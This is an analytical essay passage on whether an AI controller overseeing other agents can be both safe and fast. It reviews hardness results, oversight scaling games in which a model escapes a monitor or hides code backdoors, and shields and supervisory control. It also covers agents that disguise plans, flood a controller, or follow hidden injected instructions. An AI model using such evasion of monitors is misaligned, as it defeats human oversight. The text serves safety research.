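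### Hard cases and good approximations

It is widely believed that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly, but a proof that a problem is NP-hard does not show how often the slow cases come up. A delivery robot's 60-step plan is unlikely to contain 60 actions that all affect one another. If the controller knows that the actions fall into twelve separate groups of five, it can check 32 combinations in each group, 384 in all, instead of a billion billion. Stenseke noted that many NP-hard problems are like this, in that only one part of the problem makes the work explode. If that part stays small, the whole problem is manageable.

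Agents trying to get past the controller would look for actions that take a lot of computation to judge. Modern cryptography depends on people being able to create hard problems deliberately and with little computation, and a hostile agent could use the same techniques to disguise a plan.

Approximation can help when a slightly wrong answer is almost as good as the right one. A controller doesn't need the exact risk of opening a bottle of Coke if a rough calculation shows that it is far below the limit. However, Stenseke reported that for arbitrary Bayesian networks, even approximating a probability is NP-hard. A fast method exists for networks with no probabilities close to zero, but a controller meant to prevent rare catastrophes will often need to reason about probabilities that small.

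### Predicting a program without running it

Predicting a program's output sometimes takes far less computation than running the program. A program that adds up all the whole numbers from one to a billion, one at a time, needs about a billion steps. The formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same answer with one addition, one multiplication and one division. If the controller had a method for finding such shortcuts in every program, it could judge agents with a small fraction of the computation needed to run them.

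The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, rules out such a method. It shows that computers can solve some problems within a given time limit but not within a much shorter one. The proof resembles Turing's proof about halting, with a time limit added.

1. Assume that there is a predictor that takes any program and any large number T, and always works out correctly whether the program will do harm within T steps. Assume also that it needs far fewer than T steps to do this.
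2. Write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code. If the predictor answers "harmful", the program stops without doing anything. If it answers "harmless", the program does harm immediately.
3. Because the predictor is so fast, the program gets its answer and acts on it before T steps have passed.
4. The program has then done the opposite of what the predictor said, so the predictor was wrong, and no such predictor can exist.

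The argument fails for a predictor that takes more than T steps, because the program runs out of time before it gets the predictor's answer. So the argument doesn't rule out the slow method of running the program for T steps and watching what happens. It also doesn't rule out methods that are slightly faster than this, or much faster on many particular programs. But no method that predicts every program correctly can always be much faster than running the program.

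The controller could still answer sooner by using faster hardware, carrying out about as many steps as the agent but in less time. Adding more machines of the same speed often doesn't help, because each step depends on the one before. A search through combinations is easier to divide, since a million computers can each check a millionth of the list, but that only lets the controller consider combinations of about 20 more actions.

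All this assumes that the controller only has to run the program. When an agent acts on the physical world, the controller also needs a model of whatever the action affects. A program in a chemical plant might need only a few lines of code to decide to open a valve, but predicting what happens next could require simulating the whole plant.

### Does the judge have to be stronger than the agent?

In practice, judges rely on experience and skill, as chess players do, instead of checking every combination. A controller's chances therefore depend partly on how capable it is compared with its agents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this by having language models play games against each other. One side, the *Houdini*, tries to get away with something, and the other, the *Guard*, tries to stop it. The study rated the players with *Elo* scores, the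 chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead makes the stronger player a ten-to-one favourite. Each model had a score for general ability and separate scores for its skill as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game.

In the first of the four games, Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the Guard decides which is correct. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program and the Guard inspects the code for anything suspicious. In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates events and decides whether the AI got out.

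Engels and colleagues then used the results to calculate how well a weak model could oversee a much stronger one by working in stages. A trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Every stage has to succeed, so five stages with a 90% chance each would all succeed only 59% of the time. When the final Houdini was 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, the calculated success rates were 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. Bigger gaps gave lower rates. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time in a single debate with two sides.

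In these calculations the overseer is weaker than the agents it supervises, whereas the Sysop and the AI Nanny are supposed to be far stronger than theirs, at least at first. The percentages therefore don't apply to them directly, though they would become relevant if the Sysop's inhabitants overtook it. The Guards' gains from being more capable are more relevant, and they are encouraging for a strong controller. In Debate and Wargames, more capable models were better Guards but hardly any better as Houdinis. In Mafia, they were better in both roles and gained more as Guards.

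Backdoor Code is less encouraging, because greater ability helped the Houdini a lot and the Guard very little. This is partly because weaker models often failed to write a backdoor that worked. Among working backdoors, those written by smarter models were no harder to detect. Still, finding hidden flaws in other people's programs is close to what the Sysop would have to do, and extra intelligence didn't make the Guard much better at it in this game. The players included models such as GPT-4o, so extending these trends to a superintelligence would be a guess.

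A strong controller might save computation by leaving routine judgements to a much simpler filter. However, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter that uses much less computation than the model can reliably catch everything harmful. Like the hardness results, this concerns the worst case, so a simple filter may still do well on ordinary requests, but the controller couldn't rely on it against an agent trying to fool it.

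### How much computation goes into judging

Judging a plan can take far more or far less time than proposing it. An agent can string together 60 random actions in a millionth of a second, but checking every shortened version of that plan would take the computer in the table 37 years. A hostile agent could swamp the controller with such plans unless the controller limited the effort it spent on each. An engineer, on the other hand, might spend a year designing a bridge that the controller could check in an afternoon.

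The average is what matters for society as a whole. Suppose that for each unit of computation the agents use, the controller needs *f* units on average to judge what they do. The total is then 1 + *f* units, and judging takes up *f*/(1 + *f*) of it.

If judging an action takes a tenth as much computation as performing it, so that *f* is 0.1, judging takes up about 9% of all computation. Many people would accept that in exchange for protection against catastrophe. If the controller runs every agent's program a second time to see what it does, *f* is about 1, and judging takes up about half of all computation. If the controller also has to simulate the agents' surroundings, and *f* rises to 10, judging takes up 91%.

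## What delay costs

A society that uses 9% of its computation for judging might run almost as fast as before or might nearly stop, depending on how often agents have to wait for a judgment and how long each one takes.

### Waiting for each step

Extra judges working in parallel raise throughput, but they don't shorten any single judgement. The delay hardly matters to an agent with a thousand unrelated errands, which can submit them all at once. But an agent whose steps depend on one another has to wait for each judgement in turn, because it can't choose its second step until it has seen the result of the first.

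Suppose such an agent takes time *t* for each step, and the controller takes time *d* to judge it. Each step then takes *t* + *d*, which is 1 + *d*/*t* times as long as before. The table shows the effect of one-millisecond judgements.

| Time per step | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 1.001 times |
| 10 milliseconds | 1.1 times |
| 1 millisecond | 2 times |
| 1 microsecond | 1,001 times |

If the Sysop took a millisecond to judge each action, a person who made a decision every second would lose about a minute of each waking day and probably never notice. A program with microsecond steps would need two years and nine months to do what used to be a day's work. The Sysop's inhabitants would therefore notice the delay more as they became faster.

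A faster controller reduces the delay. If judging a step takes *f* times as much computation as performing it, and the controller computes *s* times as fast as the agent, the slowdown is 1 + *f*/*s*. With *f* at 10 and *s* at 100, the agent takes only 10% longer. The controller can also judge several steps together. Suppose each step takes a microsecond and each judgment takes a millisecond. If the controller could approve a thousand steps in one judgment, the slowdown would fall from 1,001 to 2. But the agent would have to commit to all thousand steps in advance, and a long plan can take far longer to judge than a single step.

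### Waiting in a queue

A controller also gets slower as it gets busier, even while it has spare capacity, because proposals sometimes arrive in bunches. In the simplest model of a queue, proposals arrive at random, judgements vary randomly in length, and a single judge takes the proposals in order. The mean time from proposal to answer is 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both measured per second. The times below assume a capacity of a million judgements a second.

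| Proposals per second | Mean time to an answer |
|---|---|
| 500,000 | 2 microseconds |
| 900,000 | 10 microseconds |
| 990,000 | 100 microseconds |
| 999,000 | 1 millisecond |
| 1,000,000 | no limit |

If a million proposals arrived each second at even intervals, the judge could just keep up. When they arrive unevenly, the judge is sometimes idle, and it never makes up the lost time.

Increasing the number of proposals from 990,000 to 999,000, less than 1%, makes the average wait ten times as long. A small group of agents could therefore slow everyone down by submitting pointless proposals. The controller could ration proposals or keep a lot of capacity idle. It could also take urgent cases first, but then every agent has a reason to say its case is urgent.

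### The limit set by light

However fast the controller thinks, its answer is delayed by the time signals take to travel. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip to the far side of the Earth, 20,000 kilometres away along the surface, takes at least about 130 milliseconds. An agent that takes one step every microsecond could take 130,000 steps in that time. A signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are, so a driver on Mars who asked a controller on Earth for permission to brake would wait at least six minutes.

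A judge must be within 150 metres of the agent to answer within a microsecond, even if the judgement itself takes no time. A controller of a large region therefore needs local parts that can decide without waiting for the centre, and it has to keep their decisions consistent. The Sysop, meant to be a single mind that looks after all of human space, would in practice have to be a great many judges, each with up-to-date information about its own neighbourhood and older information about everywhere else.

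### Answers that come too late

The world changes while the controller thinks, so its answer may be right for a situation that no longer exists. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem with *shields*. A shield is a program that receives an agent's actions, passes on the safe ones and replaces the unsafe ones.

To build a shield, designers model the situation as a game in which the agent tries to avoid harm and everything else makes the worst possible moves. A computer works out every position from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever happens. The shield allows any action that keeps the agent in those positions. Within its model of the world, it prevents all harm and blocks only actions after which the agent could no longer guarantee safety.

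With a delay, the shield works from where everything was a few steps ago. It has a record of what its own agent has done since then, but not of what anyone else has done, so it can allow an action only if the action is safe in every situation that could have arisen. In one of the tests, a pedestrian could move one metre in each half-second step. With a three-step delay, she might be three metres closer to the car than her last recorded position, and the shield had to brake as if she were.

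Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator, with a car they had deliberately made reckless. Their shields prevented every collision but braked earlier as the delay increased. At an intersection, the shields with longer delays also kept switching on and off, because they were built to handle the worst case, which often didn't happen.

In a second experiment, a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it at random, and the shield kept them from colliding. The robot's score over 2,000 steps, averaged over 100 games, was 42.5 with no delay, 34.3 with a delay of one step, 31.5 with two and 26.8 with three. A three-step delay therefore reduced the score by 37%, and more than half of that loss came with the first step. The number of times the shield overruled the robot rose from 90.9 to 122.0.

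These percentages come from a toy world and would presumably be smaller with a slower child. But any sound judge with old information has to allow for more possibilities, so it forbids more.

A shield that tolerates longer delays also takes more computation to build. The shield for the intersection took 13 seconds to compute for one step of delay, 48 for two and 167 for three. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the delay. It is done before the car sets off, so it doesn't delay the car.

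Cano Córdoba and colleagues also calculated the longest delay at which an agent in each position stays safe. A controller could use this as its deadline for deciding. It could also steer agents away from positions where the deadline is very short.

### What to do in the meantime

Some agents can't wait for the controller to decide. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second towards a mountain gets a kilometre closer every four seconds, even if the controller is still judging the next turn. The controller needs a fallback action that is safe in the circumstances, which for an aircraft can't be doing nothing.

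Engineers have a standard design for this, the *Simplex architecture*. It pairs a main program that performs well but is too complicated to verify with a less capable backup that is simple enough to test exhaustively. A *decision module* checks what the main program proposes and switches to the backup when necessary. (Engineers call the two programs controllers, but the decision module does the job of a controller in the sense used here.) *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a preset manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

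The decision module has to act while the backup can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a set of *recoverable* states, from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. The module commonly switches to the backup a little before the system reaches the edge of this set. The margin depends on how fast the system can change and how long until the next check.

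A car driving towards a wall at 20 metres a second, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres a second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. If the decision module checks the car every tenth of a second, it has to allow another 2 metres, because the car may travel that far before the next check. With a check every second it has to allow another 20 metres, and with one every ten seconds, another 200. The car could safely use most of those 200 metres if the checks were more frequent.

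This design weakens the objection because the urgent question is much easier than the one the controller was supposed to answer. The decision module only has to determine whether the backup will still work after the next step, not where the main program's actions will eventually lead. For example, a laboratory could grow a culture in a sealed room while the controller spends a month studying the project, as long as the controller can still sterilise the room. The controller needs its final answer only when somebody wants to open the door, so nobody has to wait for it before then.

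The quick check has to be reliable, however. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a Simplex system is safe only if the backup and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle, so a controller can't skip a check when it is busy. The quick check can also be too strict. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching conditions worked out in advance take very little computation to apply but can be conservative. Other designs do more of the proof while the system is running. Even with a single machine, then, engineers face a smaller version of the choice between slow and restrictive control.

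A backup doesn't always need to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that requirement with checks during operation. In one case study, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands. This matters because a controller over a whole society would need backups for thousands of activities and could hardly verify them all beforehand.

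Some actions can't be safely interrupted or undone. A surgeon can often stop an operation partway by controlling the bleeding and closing the wound, but not between taking out the old heart and putting in the new one. The controller has to decide before that stage begins and then leave her alone. Similarly, no one can recall a published recipe for a pathogen. For actions like these, the controller has to choose between making the agent wait, blocking the action, and taking the risk.

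### Delay on a cosmic scale

The losses described so far are of time and opportunities for particular agents. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how much humanity as a whole might lose through delay. His estimate covers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10 to the power 13 stars. If a civilisation used the energy of those stars to run simulated human minds, it could support about 10 to the power 38 lives per century. Each second of delay in colonising the supercluster would then mean the loss of about 10 to the power 29 potential lives. If the stars supported only biological humans, ten billion to a star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

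Despite these losses, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few years or decades wastes a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) similarly argued in *The precipice* that the galaxies moving beyond our reach each year are only about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach.

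By this reckoning, cutting the risk of extinction by one chance in five million would be enough to make up for the AI Nanny's 200-year delay, even if nothing at all happened during that time. The calculation depends on Bostrom's utilitarian assumptions, under which preventing a happy life from ever starting is as much a loss as any other.

It doesn't apply so easily to the Sysop, which would delay every action for as long as it exists. Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* offers a way to compare the two cases. It draws a curve of how much value humanity produces each year, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A single delay shifts the curve to the right. If something external, such as the stars burning out, fixes the end date, the loss is roughly the length of the delay times the difference between the yearly value at the end and the yearly value now, and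 it doesn't grow with the length of the future.

A permanent slowdown stretches the curve of yearly value over time. Humanity reaches every stage later, and the delay keeps growing, so the loss grows with the length of the future. This loss may still be small if the yearly value soon levels off, because humanity spends most of its time on the plateau anyway. But a controller that slows every action also reduces how much happens each year on the plateau. For example, a simulated mind that has to wait between its thoughts has fewer of them per century. This lowers the whole curve, which Ord calls a diminution.

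If value is proportional to how much happens, a slowdown by a factor *s* leaves 1/*s* of the value. A controller is then worth having only if it multiplies humanity's chance of survival by more than *s*. Ord gives the example of raising that chance from 80% to 81%, which multiplies it by 1.0125 and so would justify a permanent slowdown of at most 1.25%. The agent with microsecond steps was slowed by a factor of 1,001. That slowdown could be worthwhile only if humanity's chance of survival without the controller were below one in a thousand.

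This is consistent with Bostrom's figure of ten million years. If the future lasts a billion years, losing 1% of every year adds up to ten million years. His figure seems to justify almost any delay only because it applies to a temporary delay.

A permanent slowdown might do much less harm if humanity's end depends on its own progress, for instance because it will eventually invent something fatal. A slower civilisation would then also reach its end later, and the same things would happen over more time. Ord stresses that the value of faster progress depends heavily on whether this is so. However, a successful controller would prevent endings of that kind. The remaining ones would come from outside, at times that don't depend on humanity's progress, so a slowdown would still lose a great deal.

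The other possibility is that energy eventually runs out, rather than time. Ord mentions the idea, from *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), that a civilisation might gather resources early and use them much later, when it can use them more efficiently. An agent that consumes nothing while it waits for the controller can do its thinking later. The future would then lose mainly the energy the controller spends on judging. Starlight that nobody collects during the delay would still be lost.

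People alive now have more reason to be impatient. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to balance safety against speed, because those people may die of old age before the benefits arrive. About 170,000 people die every day, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a heart patient who can have a risky operation now or wait for a safer one while the disease continues. In Bostrom's models, the best delay before launching superintelligence is usually no more than a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The models assume that a successful launch would lead to very long lives, but the trade-off is similar for a controller that holds up medical research. Patients would hardly notice a millisecond's wait before each of their own actions, but if the AI systems looking for a cure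 ran at half speed, they could take ten years to find it instead of five.

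## How much a safe controller must forbid

A controller can avoid delaying agents by refusing any action it has not cleared. Whether people could tolerate this depends on how much it refuses, which a count of false blocks measures only roughly.

### What it means to be restricted

Suppose Anna tries ten thousand harmless things in a year. One controller blocks fifty of them (0.5%), all as minor as parking in her favourite street. Another blocks only one (0.01%), which is emigrating. Most people would rather live under the first controller. The value of the blocked actions therefore matters as well as their number, and it varies from person to person, since a ban on emigrating takes little from somebody who never wants to leave.

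The number of interventions can differ from both. If Anna applies to emigrate every week, the controller intervenes 52 times a year over a single option. If she gives up, it never intervenes, and its records stop showing false blocks. Refusals can therefore become rarer because the controller has become more lenient or because people have learned not to ask. A fairer measure is the share of harmless actions the controller would block if somebody tried them.

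Even that share can be zero under a controller that can stop anything. Yudkowsky's transparent interface, with its "illegal operation" error, draws on the idea that protection nobody notices takes nothing away from people. One school of political philosophers rejects that idea.

### A power that nobody uses

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a *republican* theory of freedom, named after the Roman republic. On his account, a person is free in a choice only if they control any power others have to interfere with it. The usual example is a slave whose kind master leaves her alone. She can do as she likes, but only while her master allows it, so Pettit counts her as unfree.

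Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, divide the republican account of freedom into two requirements. Non-interference must be robust, meaning it would continue even if the powerful party's mood or wishes changed. And interference takes away freedom only if it is arbitrary, meaning no institution forces whoever interferes to respect the interests of the people affected.

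The Sysop has more power than any slaveholder, so on the republican account the question is whether that power is arbitrary. Pettit wants the people under a power to control it. Inhabitants who can neither amend the Sysop's rules nor switch it off have no such control, even if it never blocks a harmless action. One could argue that its power is still not arbitrary because, unlike a master, a machine built to enforce fixed rules of citizenship may be unable to change course, and this could bind it more tightly than any constitution binds a government. But the builders would have imposed those limits, not the inhabitants.

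Carter and Shnayderman defend the rival *liberal* view, on which possible interference reduces a person's freedom to act only in proportion to how likely it would be if she tried the action. This view already explains much of what is wrong with the slave's position. If she escapes punishment only by flattering her master, she is unfree to do anything that would anger him, even though he never has to stop her.

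Carter and Shnayderman argue that the mere possibility of interference can't make someone unfree, because interference is always possible. Somebody could seize the state and gain arbitrary power over every citizen, so by Pettit's standard nobody would be free even in a well-run republic. The problem is worse for the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini, who keep the requirement of robustness but drop the requirement that the interference be arbitrary. Any driver could run over a pedestrian, and a wife could stab her napping husband with a kitchen knife, so on their theory the pedestrian and the husband would be as unfree as a slave.

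The Sysop, which would make the stabbing physically impossible, would replace the many small powers people have over one another with one enormous power over all of them. On the liberal view, how bad that exchange is for freedom depends on how likely the controller is to misuse its power. If there is a 1% chance that it will one day block everything, every later option is a little less secure, and counting its blocks so far would not reveal this. A Sysop also goes against the philosopher Matthew Kramer's advice, quoted by Carter and Shnayderman, that anyone who wants to prevent oppression should usually stop people from accumulating the power to oppress.

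Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, takes the middle position that living under someone else's power lowers the value of a person's freedom but not its quantity. Whichever view is right, a better judge would not solve this problem, because a controller that answers instantly and never makes a mistake still has the power to stop everyone. Domination would therefore remain an objection even if a safe controller did not have to be slow or restrictive.

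### What people avoid when somebody is watching

A controller that watches everyone may also restrict people whose actions it never blocks, because people who know they are being watched may avoid things they are allowed to do. Lawyers call this a *chilling effect*.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how extensively the agency monitored the internet. Reading about terrorism remained legal, and the monitoring blocked nobody from doing it. To test whether people read less about it anyway, Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, compared the monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after the disclosures. The topics included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (Washington Times, 2016). Views fell by nearly 30%, according to a summary by Citizen Lab (2016), the research group where Penney was a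 fellow. They fell further for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

It is debatable how much of this fall the surveillance caused. A before-and-after comparison can also pick up the effects of other changes around the same time. Interest in terrorism follows the news, and two bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, so views might have dropped that summer anyway. Penney acknowledges in the abstract that chilling effects interact with dramatic events such as wars. The steeper fall for sensitive topics fits fear better than fading interest, although those topics may also have been the most in the news. Some worried readers may have found the same facts elsewhere. The study is reasonable evidence that people avoided some lawful reading, but weaker evidence of how much.

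A controller that only blocks harmful actions as they happen, and never punishes curiosity, would frighten people less than NSA surveillance did, provided they believe it works this way. Someone reading about car bombs in 2013 could worry that an official would misunderstand their interest years later.

### The most permissive safe controller

In one setting, engineers can calculate exactly how much a controller has to block. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed the method in the 1980s as part of *supervisory control theory*, which they applied to systems such as factories. The theory describes a system by its possible states and the events that move it from one state to another. The controller can prevent some events, such as starting a motor, but not others, such as a breakdown. In the simplest version, the system has finitely many states, and the controller knows the whole model and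 always sees the current state.

*Supervisory Control of Fuzzy Discrete Event Systems* restates Ramadge and Wonham's central result. A controller can confine a system to a chosen range of behaviour exactly if no event beyond its control can carry the system out of that range. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, apply the theory to AI agents that use software tools. To find the largest safe range, they use a standard method:

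1. List all the harmless states.
2. Remove every state from which an event that the controller cannot stop leads to a state that is not on the list.
3. Check the shortened list in the same way, and continue until there is nothing left to remove.
4. Block an event only if it would take the system off the final list.

The process has to end, because each round either removes at least one state or is the last.

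Suppose a furnace can be cold, warm, hot or on fire. Its owner can heat it from cold to warm and from warm to hot, and the controller can block either step. A power surge can set a hot furnace on fire, and the controller can't stop a surge.

The list starts as cold, warm and hot. A hot furnace is harmless in itself, but hot must come off the list because a surge would then lead to fire, and the controller can't guarantee that this won't happen. Warm can stay, because a warm furnace only becomes hot if the owner heats it, and the controller can prevent that. The final list is cold and warm, and the controller blocks only the heating of a furnace that is already warm.

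No safe controller can allow more than the one this method produces. Every state that another safe controller would let the system reach is harmless, so it is on the method's list at the start. Events which that controller can't stop only lead from one of these states to another, since otherwise the system could reach a state outside the group. The method therefore never has a reason to remove any of them, and it allows every action the other controller allows. So there is a single most permissive safe controller.

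The calculation happens before the system starts. While the system runs, the controller only looks up whether it may allow the next event, so agents hardly wait. In this setting the controller is safe and fast and forbids only what safety requires, so the objection is wrong.

Safety can still require the controller to forbid many harmless actions. If a surge happens once a century, heating a warm furnace is almost always harmless. The controller stops the owner from doing it anyway, because it has to rule out a fire completely and cannot predict when the surge will come.

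### Stopping things late instead of early

How much the controller forbids depends on what it cannot stop. The table shows how the furnace's rules change with the effects of a surge.

| What a surge can do | States left on the list | What the controller blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn hot into fire | Cold, warm | Heating from warm |
| Also turn warm into hot | Cold | All heating |
| Also turn cold into warm | None | No set of blocks is enough |
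| Nothing, because the controller can stop surges | Cold, warm, hot | Only surges |

If a surge can also turn warm into hot, the method removes hot in the first round and warm in the second, because two surges in a row would start a fire. If surges can heat a cold furnace too, no controller can make the furnace safe, and nobody should install one. But a controller with a circuit breaker that stops surges can let the owner heat the furnace as much as he likes.

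Gu and Zhu found the same pattern with an AI agent that releases software. An incident can freeze all releases at any moment, and no release may go out during a freeze. In one version, the deployment system completes every release the agent starts, and the controller can't interrupt it. An incident might happen before a release goes out, so a safe controller can never let the agent start one. Gu and Zhu then added a final publishing step that the controller could refuse, which made releases possible again. The controller had to keep the system out of only two of the 32 states it could reach, both of which involved a release going out during a freeze.

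A controller that can intervene late therefore has to forbid less early on. This helps the Sysop, which is supposed to be able to stop almost anything at the last moment. But to forbid less, a controller needs more power to intervene. On Pettit's account, a controller with a circuit breaker in every house has more power over people than one that bans hot furnaces, even though it lets them do more.

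A controller can be safe by refusing everything, so Gu and Zhu also required that the agent could always end its task, even if only by abandoning it or handing it to a human. The method must then also remove dead ends and any state from which an unstoppable event leads to one. In a version of the software example where a freeze never ended and the agent couldn't abandon a release, an approved release could get stuck forever. To meet the requirement, the controller prevented approval, so nothing could be released.

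Controllers of this kind do not need to judge the agent's intentions. Gu and Zhu compared theirs with a filter that looks for malicious instructions. They simulated an agent that sometimes tried to deploy software without approval, either because a hidden instruction told it to or because it mistakenly acted too early. The filter missed some of the hidden instructions and never blocked the mistakes, so about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even with no attacker. Their controller prevented all of these deployments because it checked only whether there was an unused approval. It also refused about 1.5 premature but non-malicious requests per run, though every run still finished its task. The agent was a simple script that carried on after each refusal, and a real AI agent might have given up.

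### Where the guarantee runs out

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. One furnace has four states, ten furnaces have about a million, and a hundred have more than 10 to the power 60. For a given number of possible events, the computation required by Gu and Zhu's method grows at most with the square of the number of states. The computation is manageable for the 32 states of the software example, but not for a hundred furnaces.

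If the furnaces don't affect one another, the controller can solve the problem for one and use the same answer for the rest. It has to consider them together if they share, for instance, a power line with limited capacity. It may then have to forbid one person from doing something because of what a neighbour is doing.

A controller can enforce some rules about combinations without a list of states. Gu and Zhu's example is a rule that the agent may never deploy more releases than people have approved. The controller can keep a counter, adding one for each approval and subtracting one for each deployment, and block deployments when it is at zero. This works for any number of approvals, but it is harder to see what a controller could count to prevent every way of making a bomb.

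The guarantee also depends on the model being right, and Gu and Zhu describe several ways it could be wrong. The agent might reach the deployment service without going through the controller, or an incident might freeze releases without anyone telling the controller. The software that interprets the agent's requests might mistake a command to delete the live database for one to delete a test copy. Even with a perfect model, the guarantee covers only which actions happen, in what order and how often. If a human reviewer approves a patch with a hidden backdoor, the controller will let the agent release it. A controller of a whole society would need a model that covers every dangerous technology, and nobody can model dangers that no one has thought of yet.

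Finding the single most permissive controller also requires full observation. Suppose two neighbours, Ben and Clara, share a power line that will catch fire if both their furnaces are lit, and a furnace stays lit once somebody lights it. A controller that sees everything can let either neighbour light their furnace first and then lock the other one. A controller that can't see whether the furnaces are lit has to keep one locked permanently. It could safely lock either Ben's or Clara's, and neither choice is more permissive than the other, so there is no single most permissive controller and somebody has to decide which furnace stays locked.

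The blind controller also forbids more than the one that can see, since it has to keep one furnace locked even if nobody has lit the other. People may therefore have to choose between more false blocks and more surveillance, with the chilling effects that Penney looked for.

A similar difficulty arises when the controller can force certain events as well as prevent them, as in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (2024). For example, it might keep a hot furnace from catching fire by opening a vent or by cutting off the fuel. There is still a largest range of behaviour that such a controller can keep safe. But at each moment it has to choose one event to force, even if several would work, and that choice rules out whatever could have followed the others. As a result, there is generally no maximally permissive controller. An AI Nanny that actively protects people would constantly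 face such choices, and safety alone would not determine which option it should pick.

### Shields for learning agents

The shields in the driving and treasure-hunting experiments use much the same calculation, except that everything around the agent takes the place of the power surge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) presents shields for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trying things and receiving rewards. An unprotected agent may have to crash many times before it learns not to, and a shield can prevent those crashes while it learns.

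Alshiekh and colleagues proposed two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions at every step, and the agent picks one. A shield placed after the agent replaces the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. Both shields can forbid exactly the same actions, but the first never has to overrule the agent, so a count of interventions would show no restriction for the first shield and possibly a great deal for the second.

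As with the furnace, the shield needs a model, but a simplified one that includes only what matters for safety can be enough. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that builds the model automatically and computes the shield once, before training.

A designer can also let the agent take some risk. In one of the tool's test worlds, an agent has to cross slippery ground next to lava to reach a goal, and the designer sets the maximum risk the shield allows. If the agent could slip into the lava from almost anywhere, a shield that allowed no risk would block almost every action.

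In another test world, an adversary tries to catch the agent. Because the shield keeps the agent out of the adversary's reach, the agent can concentrate on learning its task rather than how to escape. Restriction can therefore help the agent as well as everyone else.

### When the most permissive controller refuses more often

An AI agent that receives a refusal may try again. Each retry runs the language model again, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu therefore also counted a controller's refusals to measure how much it hinders an agent. They found that the most permissive safe controller can refuse an agent far more often than a stricter one does.

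In their example, an agent can go straight to its goal or enter a room first. From the room, it can leave for the goal or try something harmful, which every safe controller will refuse. The room itself is safe, so the most permissive controller lets the agent in, while a stricter one keeps it out. Suppose the agent tries to enter the room half the time and, after a refusal, chooses again with the same probabilities. Gu and Zhu's formulas then give these averages.

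| Chance that each request made in the room is harmful | Refusals by the most permissive controller | Refusals by the stricter controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 1 |
| 99% | 49.5 | 1 |

The most permissive controller lets an agent enter situations where it could do harm, on condition that it does none. If the agent can hold back, both the agent and the controller are better off than if the controller had kept it out of those situations. If it can't, the controller will have to block its actions repeatedly.

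The 99% case could happen, because an attacker's hidden instructions might make an agent keep asking for the same forbidden thing. If the agent can call the language model only ten times, it runs out before reaching its goal in 46% of runs under the most permissive controller and 0.1% under the stricter one.

Gu and Zhu also showed how to find the safe controller that hinders the agent least, given an estimate of what the agent will ask for. This controller follows the rules of the most permissive safe controller, but also refuses actions that would lead to more trouble, on average, if allowed than if refused. Since it only adds refusals, it stays safe even if the estimate is wrong, but it may become very inefficient. For example, if the agent tries to enter the room 99% of the time but makes a harmful request there only 1% of the time, it reaches its goal in an average of 2 calls under the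 most permissive controller and 100 under the stricter one.

In the software example, the agent has to run tests and a security scan, in either order, before it asks for approval. Gu and Zhu supposed that it tends to ask to deploy too early after running the tests, but not after the scan. If the probability of such a request is above 43/60, or about 72%, the least intrusive controller makes the agent run the scan first. At 98%, running the scan first reduces the average number of extra refusals from about 24 to just over 1. These figures assume that a refusal doesn't change what the agent asks for next, but a real agent might learn from it or give up.

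An agent that knew the rules could avoid most of these refusals. Gu and Zhu assumed the controller hides the rules, because their calculations depend on this secrecy and because the rules could help an attacker. Secrecy makes sense for an agent that somebody may have hijacked, but it would be a poor way to treat people, who can hardly plan their lives around prohibitions they discover only when the controller refuses an action.

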